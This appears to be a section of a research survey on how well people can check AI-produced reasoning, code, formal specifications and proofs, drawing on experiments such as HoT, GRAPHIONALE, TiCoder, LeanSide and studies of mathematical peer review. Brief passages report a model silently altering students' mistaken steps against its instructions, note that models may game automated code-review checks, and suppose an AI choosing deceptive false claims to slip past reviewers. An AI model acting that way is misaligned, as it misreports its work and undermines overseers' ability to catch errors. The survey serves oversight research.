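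Newer tools change even more things at once. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that draws a model's reasoning as a graph, with arcs showing how errors spread from step to step, and automatically marks suspicious steps. A fact-checking tool searches the web for evidence, and a language model translates steps into logical formulas so that a solver can test whether they follow. The system flags a factual claim even when it finds no evidence either way, which favors catching errors over avoiding false alarms. The researchers interviewed 16 users, who found it helpful compared with plain text, but interviews can't show how much of the benefit came from the graph and how much from the flags.

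### Changing only the highlighting

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *HoT*. They had models mark the key facts in a question and highlight the places in the answer that used them. They collected 60 correct and 60 incorrect highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and made a second version of each by removing the highlights. 63 students then judged ten answers each, all with highlights or all without, in at most two minutes per answer.

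| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |

Highlights made people faster and more likely to accept answers. They rejected fewer right answers, but they also missed 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% without highlights. In signal detection terms, most of the change was a greater reluctance to reject answers ($c$ rose from about 0.11 to 0.45), with some loss in the ability to tell right from wrong ($d'$ fell from about 1.39 to 1.14).

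Individual scores varied widely. If the two groups were about the same size, the fall in the catch rate was about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement on right answers was less than one standard error and could easily be noise.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right more often than wrong, and estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy in practice. Their averages imply that this holds only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, readers with highlights would reject about 140 right answers, compared with 191 without highlights, but would accept 45 wrong answers, compared with 28. That would help someone who wants to get through homework quickly, but it is worse for an overseer whose job is to stop errors.

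One plausible explanation is that highlights show readers only that the numbers in the solution come from the problem, which may be true even when the solution combines them wrongly. In the car example, a model could highlight 60 and 30 in both the problem and the solution and still arrive at 45.

Zhou and colleagues borrowed their color coding from this work. Highlighting alone lowered the catch rate here, so color probably isn't what helped their students find errors. The step-by-step controls or the summary are more likely to have helped, though the two experiments used different questions and different shares of wrong answers.

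### Argument graphs for verbal and visual puzzles

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text with argument maps on two kinds of puzzle. A language model laid out its reasoning as a map of premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, linked by support or objection. The researchers made both the text and the graph from this map. The text had headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot reply, and included the full contents of every box in the graph.

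The graph still differed from the text in more than layout. Its boxes showed condensed phrases, and readers had to hover over a box to see the full statement. They could also fold and unfold branches, and colors distinguished support from objection. The text had none of these features, so the experiment compares a well-designed interactive map with well-organized prose.

The final sample was 204 people, recruited online. About half worked on verbal puzzles, such as deducing from a timeline when someone could have gone to the park, or keeping track of seven objects as people swap them. The others worked on visual puzzles, finding the figure that completes a pattern in a grid. Within each half, some people saw text and the others saw graphs.

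Each participant did 15 puzzles. For each one, they gave their own answer, read the model's reasoning and then gave a final answer. In five of the 15, the reasoning argued for a wrong answer. The researchers produced these arguments by picking a wrong answer at random and asking the model to justify it, much as a consultant in a consultancy may have to defend the wrong side.

On verbal puzzles, people followed wrong answers 14 percentage points less often with graphs, so they caught them that much more often. They also reached the right answer after flawed reasoning 13 points more often. Both results are only just significant (p = 0.033 and 0.040) and would not remain significant after a strict correction for the four outcomes the researchers tested.

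The effect on hard verbal puzzles was larger, and the statistical evidence for it was much stronger. People followed wrong answers 20 points less often and corrected them 18 points more often (p = 0.002 for both). Overall, their final decisions were right about 6 points more often, but this difference was not statistically significant. Since four of the ten hard puzzles came with wrong answers, these figures imply that people also rejected right answers about 4 points more often.

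Wang and colleagues found no benefit from a graph on easy verbal puzzles and suggest that a graph helps only when the reasoning is demanding. But only one of the five easy puzzles came with a wrong answer, so each person had just one chance to catch an error on an easy puzzle. The experiment therefore gives very little evidence about easy puzzles, though it gives good evidence that a graph helps on hard ones.

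On visual puzzles, people's final decisions were right 17 percentage points less often with graphs than with text, for easy and hard puzzles alike. The main harm was that people rejected sound reasoning 19 points more often. They did not follow wrong answers significantly more often, but they were 23 points less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. They also spent less time on each puzzle, 28 seconds compared with 37 for text.

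The kinds of error in the arguments may help explain this reversal. Before the experiment, two coders examined 60 maps the model had produced for wrong answers. Half of the maps drew a false conclusion from valid evidence, and these were most common in verbal puzzles. Another 43% contained false or invented evidence, especially in visual puzzles, where the model misdescribed the pictures. The arrows between boxes expose a bad inference, but to catch a false description the reader has to go back to the picture, and the graph doesn't help with that. Many participants asked for colors or markings on the images, including 27% of those who had seen only text.

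The benefit also depended on how much the reader enjoyed effortful thinking, which Wang and colleagues measured. People with higher scores followed fewer wrong answers when they had graphs, but they also rejected more right ones. For people with lower scores, the form made no reliable difference on verbal puzzles.

In both halves of the experiment, people preferred the form that worked less well for them. They found graphs less satisfying and harder to use than text on verbal puzzles, but more satisfying, engaging and helpful on visual puzzles. A designer who asked overseers which display they liked, and followed their answer, would therefore have chosen the worse form both times.

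### Formulas, English text and decision trees

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) used a fully formal language, unlike the two puzzle and arithmetic experiments. It tested whether people could tell if a specification for a robot's behavior guaranteed what its designers wanted. This judgment is the part of the overseer's work that a proof assistant leaves to people.

The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. $G_{[a,b]}$ means that a condition holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$, and $F_{[a,b]}$ means that it holds at some moment in that period. Researchers often call such formulas interpretable. One published example that Siu and colleagues quote is

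$$(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2) \vee (\neg\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_3),$$

where $\varphi_1 = G_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69)$, $\varphi_2 = G_{[473,490]}(v_y \geq 3.31)$ and $\varphi_3 = F_{[473,491]}(y < 10.54)$. In plain words, there are two ways to satisfy it. Either $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 while $v_y$ stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490, or $z$ fails to stay below 1.69 for the whole period and $y$ is below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491.

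The experiment used formulas about a game of capture the flag played on a grid. Blue players had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. If they answered no, they had to say whether some permitted plan could lose or no plan could satisfy the specification.

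A simplified case shows why this is difficult. Suppose blue wins by reaching the flag within 30 moves without ever coming within one square of red, and the specification is

$$G_{[0,20]}(\text{distance to red} > 1) \wedge F_{[0,30]}(\text{at the flag}).$$

The specification requires blue to keep its distance from red for the first 20 moves and to reach the flag at some point in the 30 moves. It is invalid because blue can obey it and still lose. For example, if red stands near the flag, blue can stay away until move 20, pass close to red on move 22 and reach the flag on move 26, which obeys the specification but loses. A reader can easily picture a plan that obeys it and wins, however.

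The 62 participants each judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case was shown as the raw formula, an English translation with one condition per line, or a decision tree. On average, people got 45% right. Guessing among the three options would give 33%, but half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%.

The form made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants tended to prefer the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the main problem. The sentence "blue keeps its distance for the first 20 moves and reaches the flag within 30" is easy to understand, but the reader still has to search for a plan that obeys it and loses. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, though all were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

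People were usually right about valid specifications (an effect of 0.82 standard deviations) and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose (1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found a single winning plan. The scoring may exaggerate the bias somewhat, because a person who rejected an invalid specification for the wrong reason still counted as wrong. Even so, an overseer who tends to approve specifications is least reliable on invalid ones, which are the most important to catch.

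Familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). But the 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident in their answers and no less confident when they were wrong, so their confidence didn't indicate whether an answer was correct. Those who knew less were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Writing specifications may also not prepare people well to find flaws in them, and the researchers suggest that training in auditing might help more.

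Siu and colleagues also searched for papers claiming that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret, and found 25 from 2012 to 2022. Three cited social-science research in support, but none of those three applied that research in its method, and none of the 25 tested its specifications on anyone but its authors. The survey covered only one database and one family of logics, so it is weak evidence about formal languages in general.

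### Practice at finding a losing plan

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Participants judged ten specifications in a simpler game, where blue only had to reach a target within 30 moves while avoiding red. All specifications were formulas, so the study did not compare forms. A control group just gave verdicts. Two other groups had to draw three permitted winning paths on the grid before calling a specification valid, or one permitted losing path before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification.

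The control group got 62% right, the group that drew paths 66%, and the group that drew paths with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider this accuracy unacceptable for most real uses.

Participants in the follow-up chose between only two options and were right 65% of the time overall, 15 points above chance. The earlier result of 45% was 12 points above chance, so accuracy was still low, now with longer formulas (43 to 97 symbols). Unlike in the first experiment, neither familiarity with formal methods nor the validity of the specification significantly predicted correct answers. The follow-up had fewer people and fewer cases per person, so it is weak evidence against those effects, but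 the evidence for the affirmation bias now comes mainly from the first experiment.

The paths people drew show how they went wrong. Those who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the formula well enough to draw winning paths that satisfied it, but took these as evidence that every path satisfying it would win. One participant described a better approach, imagining a "suicidal" robot that tries to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do part of this search and show people borderline cases.

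### Where a change of form helped

| Study | Comparison | What changed besides layout | Wrong answers caught | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Plain prose and interactive graph | Controls, colors, summary | More with graph | Too few cases to tell |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Plain and highlighted prose | Nothing | 17 points fewer with highlights | 6 points fewer, possibly chance |
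| Wang and colleagues, verbal | Text and graph | Condensed wording, folding, colors | 14 points more with graph | No clear change overall |
| Wang and colleagues, visual | Text and graph | Condensed wording, folding, colors | No significant change | 19 points more with graph |
| Siu and colleagues | Formula, English and tree | Little | No significant effect on accuracy | No significant effect on accuracy |

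More formal displays did not consistently do better. Pseudo-code is closer to a formal language than a graph is, but did no better in the arithmetic study, and temporal-logic formulas did no better or worse than their English translations. The two clearest gains came from displays that separated the steps and showed how each one depended on others, in tasks where the error was often a step that did not follow. Showing the structure did not help when the error came from a misread picture or a plan that nobody had thought of. These results fit the explanation that showing structure helps people catch bad inferences but not other kinds of error, though none of the researchers designed an experiment to test it. A direct test would plant bad inferences and false premises in the same set of arguments and compare how often people catch each.

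The experiments also measured these gains under favorable conditions. Researchers had planted most of the errors or told a model to defend them, and the displays included the faulty step, which a model choosing its own layout might leave out. The tasks were short, with at most seven steps in the arithmetic study and about a minute for each verdict. None of the experiments tested arguments that took hours to check, where structure might help people more or people might lose track of it.

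## Experiments on reading code and formal languages

Overseers often receive a specification or a program with no prose version to compare it with. Researchers have tested people in this position since the 1990s. Their experiments show how often people misread formal material and what they get wrong, but they can't show whether prose would have worked better, because they didn't include a matched prose version.

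### Everyday reasoning in a formal notation

Z is a notation for describing software using logic and sets. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people who knew Z, most of them academic staff or software professionals. The participants had used Z for more than four years on average, and 110 had studied formal logic. In four experiments without time pressure, they read a few lines of Z and chose which conclusion followed, or answered that none did.

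One task used this rule from a control program for a nuclear reactor:

$$\textit{coolertemp} > \textit{Maxtemp} \;\Rightarrow\; \neg(\textit{reactor status} = \textit{Ok})$$

Under the rule, if the cooler is above its maximum temperature, the program does not report "Ok". When the program does not report "Ok", the cooler may or may not be too hot, because the rule allows other reasons for withholding "Ok". Some of these trained readers took the arrow to mean "if and only if", as people often do with "if" in conversation.

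For a rule of the form "if A, then B", the results were:

| What the reader knows | Correct conclusion | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | B is true | 98% |
| B is false | A is false | 83% |
| B is true | Nothing | 85% |
| A is false | Nothing | 73% |

Some tasks were much harder than average. In the worst case, 45% of readers fell for the fallacy in the reactor example. People did better on if-then rules about realistic programs (90% correct) than on rules about colored shapes (79%). But in the other experiments, which covered "and", "or", "all" and "some", the abstract version was often easier, so realistic names do not reliably reduce errors.

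More experienced readers made fewer mistakes, but Vinter and colleagues conclude that the errors largely match those psychologists find when ordinary people reason in natural language. Their pilot study, *Reasoning about formal software specifications* (1996), had found the same. In one pilot task, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Shared errors are a particular problem for oversight, because a second reviewer is likely to miss what the first one missed.

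The wording of a formal rule can also matter when its meaning stays the same. Suppose a missile system reports either "Hit" or "Miss", and a reader has to work out what a "Hit" implies. The specification could state that if the missile is not at the target, the report is "Miss", or that if the report is "Hit", the missile is at the target. The two rules are equivalent, but the first requires the reader to reason backward. A statistical model that Vinter and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that experts would get the backward version right 95.6% of the time and the forward version 99.5%. For novices, the same model gives about 79% and 97%. The model explains only 18% of the variation in the answers, but its predictions suggest that rewording a rule within one formal language can make a large difference to accuracy.

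Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. The students answered correctly 89% of the time on Z's symbols, 79% on if-then rules and 63% on incomplete operations, which leave some situations uncovered. They scored 83% on single if-then rules, with no difference when the rule was rewritten with "not" and "or", but 66% when one rule contained another. Siu and colleagues, whose temporal-logic experiment also found many errors, point out that the 89% was only for recognizing symbols.

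The low score on incomplete operations fits the earlier finding that missing premises are hard to spot in prose. The students had to notice that the specification did not cover a case, which takes more than knowing what each symbol means.

### Misreading a rule about time

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which describes what happens at successive moments. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning whose short introduction to this logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted.

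They then asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. All had some training or experience with the logic.

| Participants | Errors from formula to English | Errors from English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

One common misreading shows how an error of this kind could defeat a safety check. Suppose someone writes this rule for a heater, where $X$ means "at the next moment":

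$$\text{Overheated} \rightarrow X(\text{Off})$$

It looks like a promise that whenever the heater overheats, it will be off a moment later. But a formula in this logic applies to the first moment unless an operator extends it to others. The rule therefore allows the following history:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheated | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Off | No | No | No | No |

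The heater is not overheated at moment 1, so the rule demands nothing, even though the heater later overheats and stays on. The intended rule needs $G$, for "always":

$$G(\text{Overheated} \rightarrow X(\text{Off}))$$

This version rules out the history above, because the heater is overheated at moment 2 and still on at moment 3. A program that checked a heater design against the shorter formula could approve a dangerous design without making an error. In English, "if it overheats, it switches off" normally applies every time the heater overheats, so a reader can supply the missing "always" without noticing. In a question with the same structure, about a red light, 8 of the 57 students and 4 of the 11 who thought aloud made this mistake. So did four of the researchers, who each saw only some of the questions.

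The word "until" caused even more trouble. In this logic, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought red could stay on forever.

The reading scores may also overstate comprehension. A person can translate the symbols for "red until green" into those three English words without knowing what they require, so Greenman and colleagues also asked whether particular histories satisfied a formula.

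Participants made about twice as many errors when writing formulas as when reading them, and the most common error was leaving out "always". The difficulty of writing formulas is a concern for tools like comparator, which rely on the overseer to write the trusted formal statement.

### Reading code without running it

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had completed one introductory programming course. For each of five problems, students first read a description of what a function should do and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read an AI-written function meant to solve the problem and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the functions contained bugs, and the researchers had told the students to expect this.

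The students predicted all three outputs correctly for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. Even when they had understood the description, they failed on the program 58% of the time. The description and a buggy program have different content, and the description came with an example, so these results aren't a fair comparison of prose with code.

In one problem, the function had to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. One buggy version then reversed each word again. For the list "ab", "ca", the correct output is "ac", "ba", but the buggy function returns "ca", "ab". A reader who recognizes the first two operations may stop there and give the output the function was supposed to produce.

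The students often seem to have done this. They did significantly worse on buggy code, and 29 of the 32 at least once gave the same answer for the description and the program when the program returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work. Zi and colleagues attribute the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Because the task was to predict outputs, the students' scores may understate the share of bugs they would have rejected. Half of them described cases where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return. Many also struggled with compact Python expressions that their course had not covered, which would be less of a problem for professional programmers. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) cites similar observations that other beginners who struggle with programming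 may overestimate how often AI-written code is correct.

### Running code and checking examples

Programmers can also run the code to see what it does. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much making this easier helps. The 17 participants, mostly students, judged AI-written suggestions for two problems. Eight used an editor that continuously showed the values of variables beside each line. The other nine had to run the code by pressing a button and add their own commands to see intermediate values.

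Only people in the group without live values failed to judge the suggestions correctly in time. Three accepted a faulty program, and three ran out of time before they finished checking. With so few participants, the difference between the groups was not significant for either problem (p = 0.206 for both).

The three people who accepted a faulty program were looking for the most frequent pair of letters in a string. The program was supposed to break ties by returning the pair that came first alphabetically, but it did not. One person never ran the code. The other two ran one suggestion on the example provided and didn't notice that the example contained a tie. One of these two also relied on a plain-English comment in the code that described ties as being resolved alphabetically. Running the program produced evidence of the bug, but participants still had to recognize that the output was wrong.

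People with live values spent less of their time reading the suggestions, though the difference was significant on only one problem (14% compared with 30%). Both groups could read and run the code, so the experiment measures the effect of making execution easier and doesn't show how people would do if they could only read the code.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, had their tool, TiCoder, choose revealing examples. TiCoder generates several programs and looks for an input on which their outputs differ. It then asks the user what should happen for that input and discards the programs that do something else. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. If both lists contain the number 1 twice, the request doesn't specify whether the result should contain it once or twice,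 and the user can settle this with one answer. Each example the user approves becomes part of a specification that a computer can check.

In the experiment, 15 programmers each did three tasks, one with each version of the assistant. Every task began with five programs that participants could run: four faulty ones written by an AI and a correct one from the benchmark that supplied the task.

| Assistant | Correct program identified | Average time |
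|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Asks the user to accept or reject two examples | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Asks the user to supply the outputs for two examples | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from accepting or rejecting examples was statistically significant. Times did not differ significantly, but participants reported much less mental effort with both versions that used examples.

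Part of the gain came from having fewer programs left to inspect. Correct answers to the two questions left three or four programs instead of five, which would raise the success rate of a random guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That increase of at most 13 percentage points is much smaller than the observed gain of 44, so the examples probably also helped people understand the task or test the remaining programs. The experiment can't separate these effects.

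The examples also introduced a new way to fail, because a wrong answer about an example makes the tool discard the correct program. The user can then succeed only by reporting that none of the remaining programs is correct. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

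Running a program removes the need to trace it by hand, which the students in Zi and colleagues' study found difficult. The overseer still has to decide which inputs to try and what the output should be. Good examples can help the overseer select inputs, but judging the output still depends on understanding the task.

### Critiques written by models

Another approach is to have a model read the code and describe its faults in prose. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to do this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

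A model's critique lets the overseer check a specific objection instead of searching the whole program. If the critique includes an input that should make the program fail, the overseer can run the program on that input. But an overseer who reads only the critique won't find bugs the model missed.

By late 2025, OpenAI was routinely using automated code review in software development. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer worked much better when it could see the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines.

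Positive reactions show that developers found the comments useful, but they don't measure what share of errors the reviewer caught, because the errors it missed produced no comments to react to. The reviewer and the system that wrote the code were also part of the same model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz adds that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

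### Prose proofs that Lean checks

A system can also use a formal language without showing it to the reader. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets students write mathematical proofs in ordinary language and checks them in Lean. A language model splits the proof into small steps and translates each one into a Lean statement, which the system then tries to prove in Lean. Another model, which doesn't see what the student wrote, translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical language so the student can compare the two versions. Steps that Lean has verified get a green mark, and the others get an error message.

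The researchers observed 23 students from a linear algebra course in two-hour sessions. None knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. The students produced 137 proofs, and people who knew the course material judged every step and every translation.

The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). One common cause was that the model tried to make the Lean code work. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the dimensions might not match, making the multiplication impossible. Lean would reject the statement, and the model would then silently correct it, although its instructions were to preserve the student's mistakes.

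Students could often detect these changes. Their judgments matched the experts' for 83% of unfaithful translations and 87% of faithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, a silent correction helped a student discover the original mistake. But the researchers had asked them about each translation, which probably made them more careful than usual. The students also knew what they had meant, whereas an overseer has to infer the intended meaning of an AI's argument from the text.

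Guo and colleagues describe three cases in which students did not notice an unfaithful translation and made unproductive revisions as a result. This usually happened when Lean had proved the altered statement and the step had a green mark. Students looked first at the steps with error messages, because those seemed to need work. They had to confirm every translation before submitting a proof, but they usually waited until all the steps were green. By then, an unfaithful translation could already have caused misleading errors in later steps.

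The system also raised false alarms. It failed to approve 15 of the 56 fully correct proofs (27%), reporting an error in 11 and calling four incomplete. These mistakes arose outside Lean's kernel, when the model searching for proofs failed to find one for a true statement or the translation left out details such as the dimensions of a matrix. An overseer who treats a failed search as a refutation will reject some sound arguments.

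At the end of each session, the researchers gave a five-minute introduction to Lean's syntax and asked the student to read the code for one step. Twenty of the 23 students said it was useful to know the code existed, but that reading it gave them no further information they needed. One said the code's existence increased their trust in the system. The test was brief and the students were beginners, so it is weak evidence of what experienced Lean users would gain.

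The other three students did learn something, but from the English comments in the code. One learned what justified a step that Lean had verified. Another learned that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero, not for the reason the student had intended. The third, who had received a confusing warning about a step, learned that the system had used the proof's conclusion to prove that step.

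## How mathematicians and students check ordinary proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in a mixture of prose and symbols, and other mathematicians judge whether each argument proves the intended theorem. Researchers call this task validation, and studies of it show what trained people can achieve by reading alone.

### Students judging short proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight US undergraduates who were learning to write proofs. The students judged four short arguments that earlier students had written for the theorem that if $n^2$ is divisible by 3, then $n$ is divisible by 3. The researchers considered only one a proof.

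One of the flawed arguments proves the converse of the theorem. It sets $n = 3m$ and calculates that $n^2 = 9m^2 = 3(3m^2)$, which shows that $n^2$ is divisible by 3 whenever $n$ is. At first, four of the eight students called the argument a proof and only two rejected it. One student said they could "see it better than the rest".

The students gave verdicts at several points in the interview. Their first and last ones were:

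| | First verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments rejected | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Sound argument accepted | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Sound argument rejected | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The remaining first verdicts were "unsure", which the interviewer no longer allowed at the end. Of all the first verdicts, 46% were correct, and Selden and Selden conclude that the students would probably have done about as well by chance. But the 46% counts "unsure" as wrong. Of the 23 definite verdicts, 15 were right (65%), so the students were hesitant as well as inaccurate.

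By the end, 81% of the verdicts were correct. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, never told them which arguments were proofs but asked questions such as where a symbol had come from. The students also reread all four arguments, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the questions. It does suggest that people can find much more than they do on a first reading.

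Most of the errors the students noticed were in notation or calculation. Only two of the eight students had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview, and only those two pointed out that the backward argument proved the converse. With so few students this may be a coincidence, but it is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the overseer could not have produced the argument.

Readers can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes a study by Alcock and Weber (2005) in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof about real numbers. Six rejected it, a catch rate of 46%, but only two (15%) had a legitimate mathematical objection.

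The appearance of a proof can influence readers too. Weber reports that trainee elementary teachers in a 1989 study by Martin and Harel accepted flawed arguments in the two-column format common in school geometry, but rejected valid proofs written as paragraphs. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) cites a study of first-year university students by Segal (2000). Over the year, the students became more willing to accept both valid and invalid arguments that used general notation and looked deductive, without getting better at telling them apart.

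### What expert readers do

Weber gave the same four arguments, and up to four harder ones, to eight research mathematicians and asked them to think aloud. None specialized in number theory, the subject of all the arguments. They had no trouble with the backward argument. One mathematician rejected it as soon as it set $n = 3m$, because this assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

Between them, the mathematicians read 225 statements that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. In the other 77 cases, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the statement:

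| How they resolved the doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| Worked out what amounted to a short proof | 15 |
| Gave an informal reason | 33 |
| Tried examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

These readers often filled in a reason that the author had left out, which researchers call a warrant. Another of the four student arguments goes straight from $n \cdot n = 3x$ to concluding that 3 divides $n$. The step is correct because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. A reader has to notice that the step needs a reason, work out a possible one and decide whether it is true.

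Mathematicians sometimes tried only a few examples. One had to decide whether every positive integer is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2 (possibly $2^0 = 1$), and accepted the claim, which is true, after trying a handful of numbers up to 6. In two cases, a single example was enough. This is a sensible shortcut if false claims usually fail on small numbers, but some don't. The claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is always prime holds for every $n$ from 0 to 39 and fails at 40, where the expression equals $41^2$. An AI system trying to get a false claim past a reader could choose one like this.

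In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 mathematicians as they judged six short proofs. They used eye tracking because thinking aloud may change how people read. Only the mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs that contained clear mistakes. Total reading time did not differ significantly between the groups, but students spent 55% of theirs looking at formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on formulas, so the mathematicians' extra attention went to the words, where most of the logical connections are. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often, which is consistent with working out how one line follows from another.

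The recordings cast doubt on the claim by several mathematicians in Weber's study that they first read through a proof for an overview and then checked the details. Inglis and Alcock found that mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof, on average, only after half of their reading time had passed, which is too late for a quick read-through. The proofs may have been too short to need one.

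### Disagreement about validity

Weber's eight mathematicians all saw how to fill the gap in the argument that left out the fact about primes, but they didn't know whether a student on that course was allowed to use this fact without stating it. Five eventually rejected the argument, all with some reservations.

Of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians, six accepted a short calculus proof and six rejected it. One said it was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". Another objected that the proof didn't make clear how it defined the exponential function.

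Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had merely overlooked a mistake, many should have changed their minds, so the disagreement seems to reflect different standards for what a proof may leave out.

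This disagreement makes catch rates harder to measure, because measuring them requires a right answer for each argument. The argument that Weber's mathematicians found hard to classify is one of the three "flawed" arguments in Selden and Selden's study. Without it, the students rejected flawed arguments in six of 16 judgments at first and 12 of 16 at the end, so the overall result doesn't change. In a study with more borderline arguments, the choice of standard could determine the result. A proof assistant removes this source of disagreement, because its kernel rejects any step with a missing reason, however obvious.

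### What referees check

Research papers are much longer than these test arguments, and referees check them before journals publish them. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 detailed referee reports. Usually, a single referee checks the proofs. The interviewees said this took them eight to ten hours on average, though one remembered spending about six weeks on a paper.

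Many referees said that they don't read proofs line by line. They look for the structure of the argument and for the steps that they wouldn't know how to carry out. A referee who has worked on the same problem often knows where the difficulty must lie, and one described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 for this reason. Referees look closely at anything suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods used or a sudden change in the level of detail. They often skip what looks plausible. One referee of a 34-page paper admitted reading only the first part carefully and simply believing the second.

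Referees usually know who wrote a paper, and they tend to check work by established mathematicians less thoroughly than work by recent graduates. They pay more attention when a well-known author moves into an unfamiliar area or has a history of careless papers. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who turned to computer verification after mistakes in his own work went unnoticed for years, thought the system relied too heavily on trust. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* quotes his view that a trusted author's technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct.

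Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a proof. More often, they report a step they can't follow, and the author supplies the missing details or discovers a real problem. This happened with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One of the referees, Nick Katz, regularly emailed Wiles questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed it earlier, when Wiles presented the proof in a lecture course.

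Objections can also be false alarms. One referee, reading a revised paper, no longer understood why they had objected to a proof in the first version. Sometimes the doubt can't be settled. One interviewee spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they didn't believe and found no error. Barnes and Christiano's debaters were in a similar position when they knew an argument was wrong but could not say where.

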